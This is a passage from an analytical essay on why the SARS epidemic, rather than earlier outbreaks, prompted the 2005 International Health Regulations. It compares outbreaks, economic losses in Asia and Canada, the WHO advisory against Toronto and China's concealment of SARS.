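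Under syndrome reporting, a doctor in Malaysia could have reported Nipah without knowing its cause. The outbreak was therefore a good argument for wider rules, and it had also spread to a rich country. Yet WHO ended the syndrome trial that same month, and again no new international law followed. Giesecke's account of the following year suggests that Nipah had not made the revision any more urgent.

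Neither virus spread easily from one person to another. Fidler's *SARS* (2004) identifies this as the main difference between SARS and most other new diseases of the preceding twenty years, which spread poorly between people or depended on food, insects or particular local conditions. Fidler calls SARS the first epidemic since HIV/AIDS to threaten the whole world. On this view, governments had been right to regard the earlier outbreaks as mostly local. Killing the poultry in one territory or the pigs in one country was enough to end them, and no government elsewhere had to change its behaviour.

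### HIV/AIDS as a counterexample

By 2003, HIV/AIDS had spread to every part of the world, including the richest countries, and had killed about twenty million people by estimates made at the time. It had probably done far more economic damage than all the other outbreaks together, but the damage built up over decades through lost workers, medical costs and broken families, so there is no single figure to compare with those for India or Peru. If deaths or total losses were enough to change the Regulations, they would have changed in the 1980s because of HIV/AIDS.

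In mid-2003 the journal Nature asked whether the alarm over SARS had been out of proportion. By its estimate, influenza would kill up to half a million people that year, and malaria, tuberculosis and AIDS at least a million each. Governments accepted new rules after SARS, though it killed less than a thousandth as many people as AIDS did that year.

AIDS had also exposed the weaknesses of the Regulations long before SARS. In the 1980s, some countries began to demand certificates showing that foreign visitors did not carry the virus. WHO replied that this was illegal because the 1969 Regulations allowed governments to require only the health documents named in the text. Fidler finds this reading unconvincing, since it would have ruled out a certificate for any new disease, even one with a sound scientific purpose. Governments generally ignored WHO's attempt to apply rules written for old epidemics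 to a new one, but no revision followed for another ten years.

Governments and international bodies responded to AIDS in other ways. Besides the turn to human rights law, these included a UN Security Council resolution in 2000 and, later, the Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, whose board includes voting members from non-governmental organisations. These measures suited the disease better than faster reporting would have. A person can carry HIV for ten years without falling ill, and the virus had already reached several continents by the time doctors described AIDS, so a rule requiring governments to report new cases within 24 hours would have done little to stop it.

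Early reporting could make a large difference with SARS. People usually fell ill within ten days of infection, and hospitals could break the chain of transmission by isolating patients and tracing their contacts. A few weeks' warning from Guangdong would have allowed hospitals in Hong Kong, Hanoi and Toronto to prepare. SARS killed far fewer people than AIDS, but it was a far better argument for the rules WHO was proposing.

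### Comparing the outbreaks

The table compares the outbreaks on five points that could explain why SARS had a greater effect. "Rich countries hit" means people caught the disease in those countries, not that their trade suffered. "Proposal ready" means WHO had a workable plan for new Regulations when the outbreak occurred.

| Outbreak | Speed of spread | Rich countries hit | Disease outside the existing rules | Cause unknown | Proposal ready |
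|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIV/AIDS, from 1981 | Worldwide, but over many years | Yes | Yes | Yes, for about two years | No |
| Cholera, Peru, 1991 | Across much of Latin America within about two years | Hardly | No | No | No |
| Plague, Surat, 1994 | No known spread abroad | No | No | No, though confirmation was disputed | No |
| Ebola, Kikwit, 1995 | No known spread abroad | No | Yes | Yes, until laboratory tests in May | No |
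| H5N1, Hong Kong, 1997 | No known spread abroad | Yes, 18 cases | Yes | Briefly | No, first draft still in preparation |
| Nipah, Malaysia, 1998–99 | To Singapore, through pigs | Yes, 11 cases in Singapore | Yes | Yes, for about six months | No, syndrome reporting on trial |
| SARS, 2002–03 | To several countries and two continents within days of reaching Hong Kong | Yes | Yes | Yes, for several months | Yes, since 2002 |

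SARS differed from all the other diseases in the table in two ways. It was the only one to spread quickly between continents from person to person, and the only one to arrive when WHO had a workable proposal. The other columns do not set it apart, since AIDS, H5N1 and Nipah were also outside the Regulations and had reached rich places, and the causes of AIDS and Nipah were also unknown for some time.

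The unknown cause of SARS may still have added to the effect of its rapid spread. According to WHO's *Severe acute respiratory syndrome (SARS)* (2003), hospital staff in the first cities SARS reached did not know they were dealing with a new disease and treated patients without protective equipment. Many became infected, and the disease then spread into the wider population. With a familiar disease, staff could have tested patients and isolated them from the start.

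The column on rich countries also groups together outbreaks of very different sizes. The eighteen influenza cases in Hong Kong and the eleven infected slaughterhouse workers in Singapore did not disrupt life there for long. SARS infected far more people in both places, and airlines and hotels lost customers across the region. SARS would therefore stand out more if the column listed cases or losses instead of yes or no. Much of the difference comes from how fast SARS spread, which WHO attributes to the volume of air travel. WHO adds that close links between economies increased the cost and instant communications spread alarm. But news spread just as fast in 1994, when television viewers abroad saw people in masks leaving Surat, and no new rules followed within the next eight years.

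The comparison cannot prove that a fast epidemic and a ready proposal were together enough to break the deadlock, because it covers only seven outbreaks, while five yes-or-no questions allow 32 combinations of answers. SARS is also the only case that combined speed with a ready proposal, so the table cannot show whether both were needed. Separating their effects would require a fast epidemic with no proposal ready, or a slower one that arrived between 2002 and 2005.

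The cases are also not independent of each other. Surat has a "no" in the last column, but it helped start the revision that eventually produced the 2002 proposals, and so contributed to the "yes" for SARS. Governments in 2003 also remembered the earlier epidemics, and may have been more willing to accept new rules after seeing the old ones fail several times. If so, SARS gets some credit that belongs to the earlier outbreaks. The five columns also leave out other differences, including China's concealment, WHO's response and the recent anthrax attacks in the United States.

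The 1968 influenza pandemic comes close to being a case in which a disease spread fast but there was no proposal for replacing the existing rules. The new strain appeared in Hong Kong in July, reached Europe and North America within months, and killed around a million people worldwide. Davies and colleagues note that WHO's deputy director-general, Pierre Dorolle, was warning that year that the growth of air travel was making the existing rules less effective. The following July the Assembly adopted the 1969 Regulations, which kept the old approach of listing specific diseases and did not add influenza, even though the pandemic had hit rich countries. This suggests that a fast-spreading disease was not enough to change the approach without a workable alternative to the list. But influenza was a familiar disease that killed only a small share of those infected, and manufacturers had begun producing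 a vaccine within months, so the pandemic may have frightened governments less than SARS did.

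## Economic losses in Asia and Canada

SARS killed 774 people and, by a much-cited estimate, cost the world economy about 40 billion US dollars in 2003. Medical care accounted for very little of this total. Losses on this scale could have persuaded governments that they needed earlier warning of outbreaks abroad. Whether they did depends largely on which governments bore the losses and what they then asked for.

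### How a small epidemic became expensive

The estimate comes from *Estimating the Global Economic Costs of SARS* (Lee and McKibbin, 2004). Economists had usually measured the cost of an epidemic by adding medical bills to the income lost to illness and death. By that method SARS cost little, since it infected only about eight thousand people and nine in ten recovered, most of them quickly.

Most of the economic damage occurred because people who never caught SARS stopped travelling, shopping and eating out in affected cities to avoid being near strangers. In *The Impacts on Health, Society, and Economy of SARS and H7N9 Outbreaks*, which compares the two epidemics in China, an official remembers eating dinner in an almost empty restaurant. Businesses that stayed open had to spend more on precautions.

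Investors also came to see the region as riskier. Lee and McKibbin thought this effect could be very large in China, which depended on foreign investment and whose government had responded to the outbreak in a fragmented and secretive way. An investor who took that response as a sign of how China was run might demand a higher return on any project there, even a factory unrelated to tourism.

Economists therefore had to estimate fear above all, and they had no established way to do it. At a CIA-sponsored workshop on SARS in June 2003, experts pointed out that economists' models of epidemics left out fear.

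### Lee and McKibbin's model

Lee and McKibbin used G-Cubed, an existing model of the world economy that links countries through trade and capital flows. They simulated three shocks to mainland China and Hong Kong. Demand fell by 15 per cent in the service industries most exposed to SARS, such as shops, hotels, restaurants and airlines, and costs in those industries rose by 5 per cent. The country risk premium, the extra return investors demand for investing in a particular country, rose by two percentage points. They then halved the shocks because the outbreak had lasted about six months rather than a full year.

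They scaled these numbers down for other countries using a rough index of exposure to SARS, based on the number of cases and indicators such as tourist arrivals and health spending. A country with half of China's exposure got half of China's increase in the risk premium. They also adjusted the shocks to services for the share of shops, hotels and transport in each country's service sector. They then used the model to compare each economy in 2003 with the path it would have followed without the outbreak.

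In this simulation, Hong Kong lost 2.63 per cent of its gross domestic product (GDP) and mainland China lost 1.05 per cent. Hong Kong fared worse because it relied much more on services, especially those exposed to the outbreak, and more on regional trade. Taiwan lost 0.49 per cent and Singapore 0.47 per cent. Both had floating currencies, which could fall when investors became nervous, so their interest rates did not have to rise.

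Lee and McKibbin also ran a second version, in which the shocks were just as large in the first year but then faded over ten years. One can read this as a world in which investors expect new epidemics from China every year. The global loss in 2003 rose from about 40 billion dollars to about 54 billion, entirely because of these expectations. Capital flowing out of Hong Kong rose from around 0.3 per cent of GDP to 1.4 per cent, and investment fell.

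This second result gives governments an economic reason to want better rules even between epidemics, because a credible promise of early reporting might keep investors from pulling out. But the benefit would have gone mainly to East Asia. Richer economies outside the region lost less in 2003 when investors expected SARS to return than when they did not, because they received some of the capital that left China and its neighbours.

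Lee and McKibbin called their assessment preliminary, and its inputs were guesses taken from what financial analysts were saying at the time. The model assumed that 30 per cent of firms and consumers correctly foresaw how the shock would develop, while the rest followed rules of thumb. Lee and McKibbin conceded that correct foresight was a poor assumption for a disease nobody yet understood. They had already changed the numbers once. The first version, Lee and McKibbin (2003), in *Globalization and Disease*, used a risk premium of three points and a year-long shock. It is dated 20 May 2003, when the World Health Assembly was in session and the outbreak was still going on.

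### What national statistics recorded

In *The economic impact of SARS*, Keogh-Brown and Smith (2008) checked the forecasts against official statistics from countries with at least five cases. They looked for a dip in the second quarter of 2003 and, in some Asian countries, in the first quarter. Where possible, they estimated the normal level from the same quarter of 2002 and 2004, and counted the shortfall as the effect of SARS.

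The measured losses were much smaller than forecasts of 30 to 100 billion dollars. Of fifteen countries and territories with usable GDP figures, only Hong Kong, Canada and Singapore showed a noticeable drop, though growth figures also revealed one in mainland China and Taiwan. Losses seldom lasted longer than a quarter, and postponed purchases often made up for them in the following months. Hong Kong's GDP fell short by 3.7 billion US dollars, including about 260 million in restaurants, measured by lost receipts, but it returned to its earlier level before the end of the year. Singapore's hotels lost about 120 million US dollars.

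Keogh-Brown and Smith concluded that SARS had been far less of a disaster than the media and the models had suggested, but Lee and McKibbin's revised model was fairly accurate for the places that suffered most. Hong Kong's economy produced about 160 billion dollars in 2003, so a shortfall of 3.7 billion is roughly 2.3 per cent, compared with 2.63 per cent in the model. For mainland China, *Infectious disease and economics* cites an official Chinese figure of 0.8 per cent of GDP, compared with 1.05 per cent in the model. The two studies differ more over the rest of the world, where the statistics cannot show which is right. Keogh-Brown and Smith often could not distinguish an effect of less than one per cent from normal fluctuations in the data, and the model put the annual loss below half a per cent everywhere outside Hong Kong and the mainland.

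The real global cost may thus have been well below 40 billion dollars, though nobody has measured it directly. But governments negotiated the new Regulations in 2004 and 2005 with the early forecasts in mind, and the correction appeared only after the Regulations had come into force.

### The advisory against Toronto

Canada was the only country outside Asia with a large outbreak. On 23 April 2003, WHO advised travellers to postpone all but essential trips to Toronto. It issued the same advice that day for Beijing and Shanxi province, and had already done so for Hong Kong and Guangdong.

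The WHO advisory surprised Canadian officials. A WHO official later said that advance notice had gone to the federal government by e-mail and perhaps got lost, but nobody could confirm this. Health Canada, the federal health department, sent a formal protest. Toronto's mayor, Mel Lastman, demanded that WHO come and investigate the city at once. Doctors there thought the outbreak was already subsiding and wondered why WHO had not issued an advisory for Singapore, which had 189 probable cases to Toronto's 140 and a cluster in a public market.

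WHO's stated reasons were the size of the outbreak, cases that investigators had not traced to a known patient, and infected people who had travelled abroad from Toronto. Part of the problem was that WHO had poor information about what was happening in the city. It dealt with the federal government, but in Canada the provinces manage outbreaks. Wilson, McDougall and Upshur (2005) point out in *The New International Health Regulations and the Federalism Dilemma* that Ottawa could get data from Ontario only if the province chose to share them. Federal officials sometimes learned new facts from Ontario's daily press conference.

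Ontario's health minister, Tony Clement, flew to Geneva with a group of experts, and WHO withdrew the advisory effective 30 April. Canada agreed to screen passengers at its airports. Toronto celebrated while the virus was still spreading unnoticed in a hospital. After staff relaxed their precautions, it infected another 79 people, according to Braden, Dowell and colleagues (2013), in *Progress in Global Surveillance and Response Capacity*.

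### What Toronto lost

The usual figure for Toronto's loss is C$950 million, or 0.5 per cent of the city's GDP. It comes from the Conference Board of Canada's *The Economic Impact of SARS*, a May 2003 briefing that forecast the effect of the whole outbreak, though later accounts sometimes attribute the loss to the advisory alone. The briefing forecast a loss of C$1.5 billion, or 0.15 per cent of GDP, for Canada as a whole. Hotel Online broke down Toronto's loss into C$350 million from tourism, C$220 million from the airport and C$380 million from shops.

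The Conference Board did not estimate the effect of the advisory separately, and doing so would have been hard because visitors had begun to stay away in March. Hotels in the Toronto area lost an estimated C$39 million in April, iNFOnews reports, but the advisory covered only the last week or so of that month. Many travellers may never have heard of WHO's advice and may have stayed away because they read about SARS in the newspaper. Nobody knows how much the advisory added to the losses, but it surely made them worse, particularly for spending by overseas visitors, which the Conference Board expected to fall by 40 per cent in the second quarter.

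The forecast also assumed that the outbreak would be over by the end of May, but it was not. However, the Conference Board warned that the war in Iraq and fear of terrorism would hurt Canadian tourism almost as much as SARS. Air Canada blamed SARS for more than C$400 million in lost revenue in the second quarter, according to TravelMole's *SARS hits Air Canada results*.

Keogh-Brown and Smith's figure for Canada is much higher, at C$5.3 billion (US$4.3 billion) for hotels and restaurants alone. But they attributed the entire shortfall between March and September to SARS, including whatever the war had caused, and they counted revenue, which is larger than a business's contribution to GDP. The Bank of Canada estimated the loss at just over 0.1 per cent of GDP, according to Edmonton's Business in *Coronavirus outbreak could impact Canadian economy*. This is close to the Conference Board's forecast,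 and the lower figures seem more credible.

| Place | Lee and McKibbin's model, share of 2003 GDP | Recorded data, from Keogh-Brown and Smith | Other estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong Kong | 2.63% | US$3.7 billion of GDP | |
| Mainland China | 1.05% | 3.1% in the second quarter | 0.8% of 2003 GDP (Chinese statistics bureau) |
| Taiwan | 0.49% | A visible dip in growth | |
| Singapore | 0.47% | US$0.12 billion in hotels | |
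| Canada | | US$4.3 billion in hotels and restaurants | C$1.5 billion, 0.15% of GDP (Conference Board of Canada) |
| Toronto | | | C$950 million, 0.5% of the city's GDP (Conference Board of Canada) |

### The Naylor report

Canada's main national inquiry was a committee led by David Naylor, the dean of medicine at the University of Toronto. Its report, Health Canada's *Learning from SARS*, came out on 7 October 2003 and contained more than 75 recommendations. The University of Toronto Magazine highlighted the proposal for a new Canadian Agency for Public Health under a chief public health officer. The committee hoped the agency would make disputes between governments less likely to endanger Canadians' health. Several people had told the committee that relations between the city, the province and Ottawa did not work.

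The committee also criticised WHO for using criteria that nobody had ever shown to be good grounds for an advisory. The number of cases depends largely on a city's size, and advising visitors to stay away does not stop residents from leaving. Of the six people thought to have carried SARS out of Canada, only one was a visitor returning home.

Most of what the committee proposed for the new agency, though, concerned Canada. In the closing chapter of the Public Health Agency of Canada's edition of *Learning from SARS*, it wrote that evidence of weak public health services had been accumulating for years, and mentioned HIV and contaminated drinking water in two towns. The government did create a national agency. A country that had lost money to SARS could thus respond by repairing its own institutions, without new international law. It needed international law only to address other countries'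 silence and restrictions and WHO's advice, which it could not control at home.

### Trade interests in the negotiations

In March, Canada suffered an outbreak that China had not reported in time, so it had reason to want stricter duties to report. By late April, others were being told to avoid Canada, which gave it reason to want a say before WHO published anything, and some protection against governments that closed their borders or turned Canadians away.

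In *Negotiating the International Health Regulations*, Whelan (2008), the Irish diplomat who chaired the talks, writes that a single SARS case was enough to badly damage a city's commerce. She also recalls that no delegation had a good answer to the argument that even a country with excellent surveillance depended on the systems of every country it traded with.

The Director-General's power to declare an emergency was more controversial. Whelan saw no realistic alternative to giving the Director-General the decision, but some delegations did not accept this at first. Because a declaration could do great economic harm, governments required the Director-General to hear the committee of experts first, and the affected state can put its case to that committee. Ontario's minister had been able to make his case only after the advisory was issued. The May 2003 resolution had already met some of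 the Canadian complaint by including a duty to inform a government before warning others. No drafting record links either provision to Canada by name.

Governments complained about the advisories but did not try to abolish them. In *SARS*, Fidler treats the Assembly's decisions of May 2003 as approval of what WHO had done, although WHO had acted without express legal authority. The Assembly made those decisions only a month after Canada's protest. Most governments seem to have wanted WHO to be able to warn them about other countries, but to be careful when warning others about their own.

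The hardest trade question was whether governments could go beyond WHO's recommendations. Some wanted that freedom. Others feared that governments would justify any restriction as a precaution and hinder travel and commerce for no good reason. When Whelan circulated her own draft in January 2005, this point was still in square brackets, which mark wording not yet agreed. It was among the last points to be settled in May. Governments kept the freedom to go further on scientific grounds, but WHO got no power to punish governments that did so without such grounds.

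A country that suffers from excessive trade restrictions may do better at the World Trade Organization (WTO), which can rule on disputes. Rushton (2009), in *Global Governance Capacities in Health*, notes that Article 57 of the 2005 Regulations does not affect states' rights under other agreements, and thinks this could give trade law priority where the two conflict. He cites the European Union's ban on beef from cattle treated with hormones, which a WTO panel rejected for lack of scientific grounds. A similar ruling could help a country in Peru's position, which could not sell its fish. It would have done very little for Toronto, which lost money mainly because tourists and shoppers stayed at home. No treaty can make people travel or shop, so the best protection against such losses was to stop the next outbreak before it reached the city.

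Governments had often kept quiet about outbreaks because they feared trade restrictions. The decision chart made the risk of such restrictions one of the grounds on which they had to report. SARS cannot be the reason for this criterion, because it dates from WHO's 2002 paper.

### Did the biggest losers push hardest?

It is difficult to show that the places that lost most from SARS were the keenest supporters of reform, as would be expected if losses drove it. Hong Kong lost the largest share of its GDP but has no seat of its own at WHO. Taiwan asked to take part in the negotiating sessions of November 2004 and February 2005, but was turned away because China objected. Mainland China had a seat and heavy losses, but its government had concealed the outbreak. Its ambassador told the February session that China could accept a text only if nothing in it harmed the sovereignty and territorial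 integrity of member states. Rushton connects this condition mainly with Taiwan, but it still suggests that avoiding another costly epidemic was not the government's first concern.

Of the four worst-hit economies in Lee and McKibbin's model, only Singapore had both a vote and a clear grievance about another country's silence. Canada had a similar grievance, but it had already co-sponsored the request for revision in 1995 and helped pay for the early work. Its losses from SARS therefore cannot explain why it first wanted reform, though they may have made it more impatient.

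Some governments that lost little also wanted reform. The United States had few SARS cases and no comparable damage, but it wanted early warning of outbreaks and a strong role for WHO, above all in investigating suspected biological attacks. Experts at the CIA's workshop stressed that American defences against epidemics depended on the competence of health officials in other countries, and they urged closer attention to outbreaks in China.

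Supporters of the economic explanation can answer that governments act on expected losses as well as past ones. Whelan's remark about a single case applied to any city with an airport. In 2004 a finance minister anywhere could read that SARS had cost tens of billions of dollars and the next epidemic might be worse. This version of the explanation fits the negotiations better, because it explains why support went well beyond the countries SARS had reached. It is also much harder to test, since every government could expect to lose something. By then, some of the expected losses would also have been from avian influenza.

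Economic losses could have affected the additions of May 2003 and the willingness to finish in 2005, but not the Executive Board's plan of January 2003, because SARS had not yet caused economic losses outside China.

### Who paid for whose silence

The 1994 plague in Surat cost India 1.7 to 2 billion dollars, or 0.5 to 0.6 per cent of an economy of roughly 330 billion. That is a slightly larger share than the model's estimates for Taiwan or Singapore in 2003. If the size of the loss were what mattered, Surat should have been as good an argument for new rules as SARS was.

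When India reported plague in Surat in 1994, it bore the economic losses itself, which made openness look dangerous. In 2003, much of the loss from SARS fell on places that had no control over how the outbreak was handled at its source. Singapore and Toronto could not make officials in Guangdong report an unusual pneumonia, and they could not have protected themselves by keeping quiet, because others had already made that decision. Economists call this an externality, meaning that the party that makes a decision does not bear all of its costs. Externalities are a standard reason for having a common rule. Surat had offered a much weaker reason, since the disease did not spread to other countries.

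Toronto's experience complicates this account, because Canada reported its cases openly and suffered economically for it, much as India had. Wilson and colleagues list economic harm as one reason a province or state might withhold information about an outbreak. They warn that a travel advisory like Toronto's could be catastrophic for a poor country that depends on tourism, and that governments that felt unfairly punished might stop supporting WHO. Governments could therefore have concluded from SARS, as they had from Surat, that reporting an outbreak openly brings economic harm, and Ontario partly did.

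Fear of similar losses did not turn more governments against strict reporting rules, probably because most found it easier to imagine themselves as the next Toronto or Singapore than as the next Guangdong. No document proves this, but the regulations they agreed on in 2005 fit this explanation, since they are strict with countries that have an outbreak and lenient with those that overreact to one.

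The losses gave governments a reason to act, but would have supported other remedies just as well as a wider duty to report. Lee and McKibbin thought their results made a strong case for spending more on public health in China and other developing countries. Keogh-Brown and Smith suggested that the money at stake could justify paying countries that report an outbreak. The 2005 Regulations provide no money for either, and Whelan recalls that developing countries were reluctant to take on duties they could not afford. A wider duty to report was the remedy that WHO had already worked out by 2002.

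## China's loss of reputation

China's silence about SARS harmed its own government as well as other countries. On 16 April 2003, WHO's representative in Beijing said publicly that other countries did not trust China's figures on the disease. Four days later, the health minister and the mayor of Beijing lost their posts. Other governments could conclude that hiding an outbreak would now do them more harm than reporting it, and that they would give up little by accepting a duty to report.

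### What officials knew and when

The first known patient fell ill in the city of Foshan, in Guangdong province, in mid-November 2002, and four of the hospital staff who looked after him later developed similar symptoms. Accounts differ on when Beijing found out. Davies and colleagues write that the provincial health authorities informed the central government that month. Reader's 2006 law review article, *The Case Against China*, says that the health ministry learned of the disease in January 2003. *China's Engagement with Global Health Diplomacy* (Chan, Chen and Xu, 2010) says that Guangdong told the central government on 8 February. These dates may refer to different levels of government, since Reader also finds that the news did not reach the top leaders until February.

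China treated information about epidemics as a state secret, which hindered its own officials. Reader repeats a report that a "top secret" document about the disease lay unopened at Guangdong's health department because everyone with clearance to read it was away for the Chinese New Year. The province's hospitals received no warning until the end of January. The authorities also kept some information quiet deliberately, because they did not want fear of a virus to reduce spending over the holiday. A duty to notify WHO might have changed that decision, but it would not have got the document read any sooner.

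WHO asked China about the outbreak in January, after picking up reports online, and got no answer. On 10 February its Beijing office received an e-mail from a former employee's son about a strange disease that had supposedly killed 100 people in Guangdong. China sent its first notification the next day. It reported five deaths, which was certainly too few, though the e-mail's figure was probably too high. On 14 February the health ministry told WHO that the outbreak was under control. A WHO team entered China on 23 February but could not get permission to visit Guangdong. When WHO issued its second global alert on 15 March, the government kept it out of the Chinese media, though people passed the news on by e-mail and mobile phone.

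### The Beijing figures

On 3 April China's health minister, Zhang Wenkang, and Beijing's mayor, Meng Xuenong, told journalists that the city had 12 cases, none of them caught there. The next day Jiang Yanyong, a senior doctor who had worked at a military hospital in Beijing, wrote to news organisations that he knew of at least 60 patients in the city's military hospitals. Time magazine had his account by 8 April, and people in Beijing were soon reading it on the internet. The mayor raised his figure to 37. According to *SARS, Governance and the Globalization of Disease* (Fidler, 2004), officials then tried to hide patients from WHO experts inspecting Beijing's hospitals.

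The gap between the official figures and other estimates, as Davies and colleagues give them, was wide from the start:

| Place and date | Official figure | Other figure |
|---|---|---|
| China, to 28 February | 305 cases, 5 deaths | At least 792 cases and 31 deaths (WHO) |
| Beijing, 3–4 April | 12 cases | At least 60 patients in military hospitals (Jiang) |
| Beijing, 16 April | 37 cases | 100 to 200 cases (WHO) |

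On 16 April Henk Bekedam, WHO's representative, told a press conference that "the international community does not trust their figures". The Politburo, the Communist Party's leading committee, met the next day and agreed to admit mistakes. On 20 April a deputy health minister publicly acknowledged that the authorities had failed to collect accurate information, and the government dismissed Zhang and Meng. It soon disclosed 295 previously unreported cases in Beijing, which raised the total from 37 to 332, far above WHO's highest estimate.

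The government then moved fast. Vice-Premier Wu Yi took over the health ministry with a budget of two billion yuan (about US$240 million), and 7,000 workers built a SARS hospital in Beijing in eight days. By May the city had reported more than 2,000 suspected or confirmed cases. Fidler notes that China brought a severe epidemic under control within two months of changing its policy, which suggests how much it could have done in January.

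### Why governments condemned China

China had not broken the 1969 Regulations, because SARS was not on their list of diseases. Fidler finds no duty to report the outbreak elsewhere in international law. WHO's constitution requires members to pay their contributions and submit general reports, but not to report an outbreak. Customary international law binds states only where they follow a practice consistently and believe that the law requires it. States had often failed to report outbreaks even when a treaty required them to, so no such custom existed. Fidler also rejects the argument that states must stop viruses, like serious pollution, from crossing their borders, partly because states routinely let pollution cross their borders, and partly because nobody had settled how careful a government would have to be with an epidemic.

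Reader disagrees. He argues that China had promised to protect health under an international covenant on economic and social rights, and that it could not keep this promise in good faith while hiding an epidemic it knew to be dangerous. He also suggests that so many states reported SARS openly that they may have created a customary duty to report. Such a duty can hardly apply to China's conduct, since a practice that emerged in the spring of 2003 could not have bound anyone the winter before. The argument from the covenant is better, but it derives a specific duty from a very general promise. Reader concedes that nobody can prove SARS would have stayed in China if the government had been open. He wanted an international tribunal that could award damages to the affected countries. Governments did not create one in 2005, but they did write down a duty to report, which China's critics had been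 unable to cite in 2003.

Other countries judged China by how its conduct affected them and how it compared with its neighbours. The US health secretary, Tommy Thompson, said that China's behaviour had led to deaths abroad. Singapore, by contrast, reported one new case shortly before 11 May, when WHO was due to remove it from the list of affected areas. Removal would have signalled to tourists and businesses that they could return, but Singapore stayed on the list until 31 May.

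China had hidden an epidemic before SARS. *From SARS to Avian Influenza* (Goldizen, 2016) describes how it covered up a blood-buying scheme, approved by local governments, that had infected thousands of people with HIV, and did not acknowledge the crisis until June 2001. A UN report criticised its censorship, but in 2002 the authorities still detained an activist, Wan Yanhai, for e-mailing government data on the scale of the problem. Foreign criticism had not made China more open, but other governments had little reason to press the matter, because HIV spread slowly and the infected blood had mostly harmed people in China.

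### The reporting decision as an inequality

A simple inequality can show why a government might once have hidden an outbreak that it would report today. It is only an illustration, with invented numbers. The government reports if

R < p × E

where R is the cost of reporting, such as lost trade and tourism, p is the chance that outsiders find out about a hidden outbreak, and E is the cost of being exposed. E includes the same lost trade and tourism, plus the loss of credibility. If the secret holds, the government pays nothing.

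Suppose that reporting an outbreak costs a government 1 billion dollars and being caught hiding it costs 3 billion. Before the internet, the chance of being caught might be 20 per cent. The expected cost of hiding the outbreak is then 0.6 billion, so the government keeps quiet. Online posts about the outbreak raise the chance to 50 per cent and the expected cost to 1.5 billion, so the government reports it. Reporting becomes cheaper than hiding when the chance of being caught passes one in three.

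| | Cost of reporting | Chance of exposure | Cost of exposure | Expected cost of hiding | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before online reporting | 1 billion | 20% | 3 billion | 0.6 billion | Hide |
| After online reporting | 1 billion | 50% | 3 billion | 1.5 billion | Report |
| After online reporting, with harsher trade bans | 3 billion | 50% | 5 billion | 2.5 billion | Hide |

In the last row, other countries react to outbreaks as they did to India's in 1994. Their bans add 2 billion to the cost whether the government reports the outbreak or outsiders discover it, but a government that hides the outbreak has a 50% chance of avoiding them. Better detection therefore does not guarantee that governments will report outbreaks if other countries punish them for it. The 2005 Regulations try to change all three quantities. WHO's use of unofficial reports raises the chance of exposure,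 a written duty to report makes exposure more embarrassing, and the limits on trade and travel restrictions are meant to lower the cost of reporting.

The inequality leaves out several things. A hidden epidemic may grow, which harms the country even if nobody abroad finds out, and a government that reports may get medical help. The person who decides to conceal an outbreak may also not be the one who suffers the consequences. A provincial official may care more about a quiet New Year than about what happens to the health minister in April. And p is very hard to know, because only failed concealments come to light. The same problem affects WHO's declaration in May 2003 that concealment was a short-term stopgap with severe consequences. China kept the extent of its outbreak hidden for five months.

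*Incentives for reporting infectious disease outbreaks* models reporting as a signalling game, in which a government has private but imperfect evidence of an outbreak and other countries have to interpret its report or its silence. It finds that not all sanctions discourage reporting. One possible reason is that restricting travel from places merely suspected of an outbreak penalises silence too. *Reporting Infectious Diseases Truthfully to Reduce Public Psychological Panic* (He, 2023) finds that governments report more truthfully when the game repeats indefinitely than when they play it once. This fits the idea of reputation, because a lie about one outbreak can affect how others treat the next report.

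Real outbreak reports also provide some evidence. *Incentives for Reporting Disease Outbreaks* (Laxminarayan, Reif and Malani, 2014) examines meningitis reports to WHO from 54 African countries between 1966 and 2002. After an outbreak linked to the pilgrimage to Mecca in 1987, travellers faced stricter vaccination requirements, and reporting fell, especially in countries that had previously reported relatively few cases. After 1996, when a new scheme gave countries access to vaccine, more reports came from countries that had previously reported no outbreaks. The paper concludes that in the long run such incentives probably matter more for prompt reporting than help with surveillance does. The study shows an association, and some of the fall may reflect less disease rather than less honesty. It also concerns what countries gain or lose by reporting, so it cannot show how much governments fear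 exposure.

### China in the negotiations

China's embarrassment could have helped the revision by making China itself more willing to accept the new rules. This would have mattered because a reporting system without China would have had a very large gap. Davies and colleagues see China's changing attitude to the revision as perhaps the clearest sign that the new norm was taking hold, but they quote nothing that Chinese delegates said in the talks of 2004 and 2005. It is also unclear how strongly China had opposed the revision before SARS. China was one of only six governments that had sent WHO written comments by March 2003, which shows at least some interest.

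China did not vote against the May 2003 resolution, which the Assembly passed unanimously. No government disputed the wider duty to report in the later talks, so China either supported it or kept quiet. China never had to declare its support, because the 2005 Regulations would bind every member that did not opt out.

The best-documented Chinese position concerns Taiwan. In early May 2003, as the outbreak there worsened, China let WHO officials visit the island, the first visit by any organisation linked to the United Nations in thirty years. But it still opposed observer status for Taiwan at WHO, and it later kept Taiwan out of the negotiating sessions. Its ambassador's warning in February 2005 about sovereignty and territorial integrity is consistent with this position. China could have held it while sincerely favouring prompt reports, or while accepting them only because open opposition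 would have looked bad so soon after SARS. The evidence supports the claim that China did not obstruct the new reporting duty, but not the stronger claim that SARS had changed its views.

### A clear example of what to forbid

China's conduct could also have influenced other governments, regardless of what China itself had learned. Before 2003, delegates who wanted a duty to report unknown diseases had to rely largely on hypothetical cases. Afterwards they could cite China, whose government had said nothing about a new pneumonia, left WHO's questions unanswered and repeated a case count that was far too low. The 2005 Regulations forbid the first two by requiring states to report unexplained events and answer WHO's questions.

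China's delay also showed why speed mattered. Its first notification came twelve weeks after the first known case. Resources' *The Right Combination of Carrots and Sticks*, written a few years later, notes that plans to contain a deadly influenza pandemic depend on recognising spread between people within about three weeks.

There is better evidence for this influence on other governments than for a change in the Chinese government's own attitude. Delegates cited SARS more than any other outbreak, and Davies and colleagues note that no state wanted to be the one that broke the deal. A delegate who opposed the duty to report would have seemed to be defending China's concealment of the outbreak. But delegates may also have cited SARS because of its cost or WHO's travel advisories, and the records do not show how often they had the concealment in mind. China's example mainly made the basic design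 of the rules harder to argue against. It did little to shape that design, most of which WHO had proposed in 2002.

### Foreign opinion or domestic legitimacy

Goldizen examined China's policy on infectious disease between 2000 and 2013 and concluded that international pressure cannot explain the changes without the government's domestic interests. The government had strong domestic reasons to act in April 2003. Hundreds of people in Beijing were ill, the public no longer believed official statements, and a new leadership under Hu Jintao and Wen Jiabao had just taken office. The political scientist Huang Yanzhong, whom Fidler quotes, called the epidemic the leadership's most severe social and political crisis since the 1989 Tiananmen Square crackdown.

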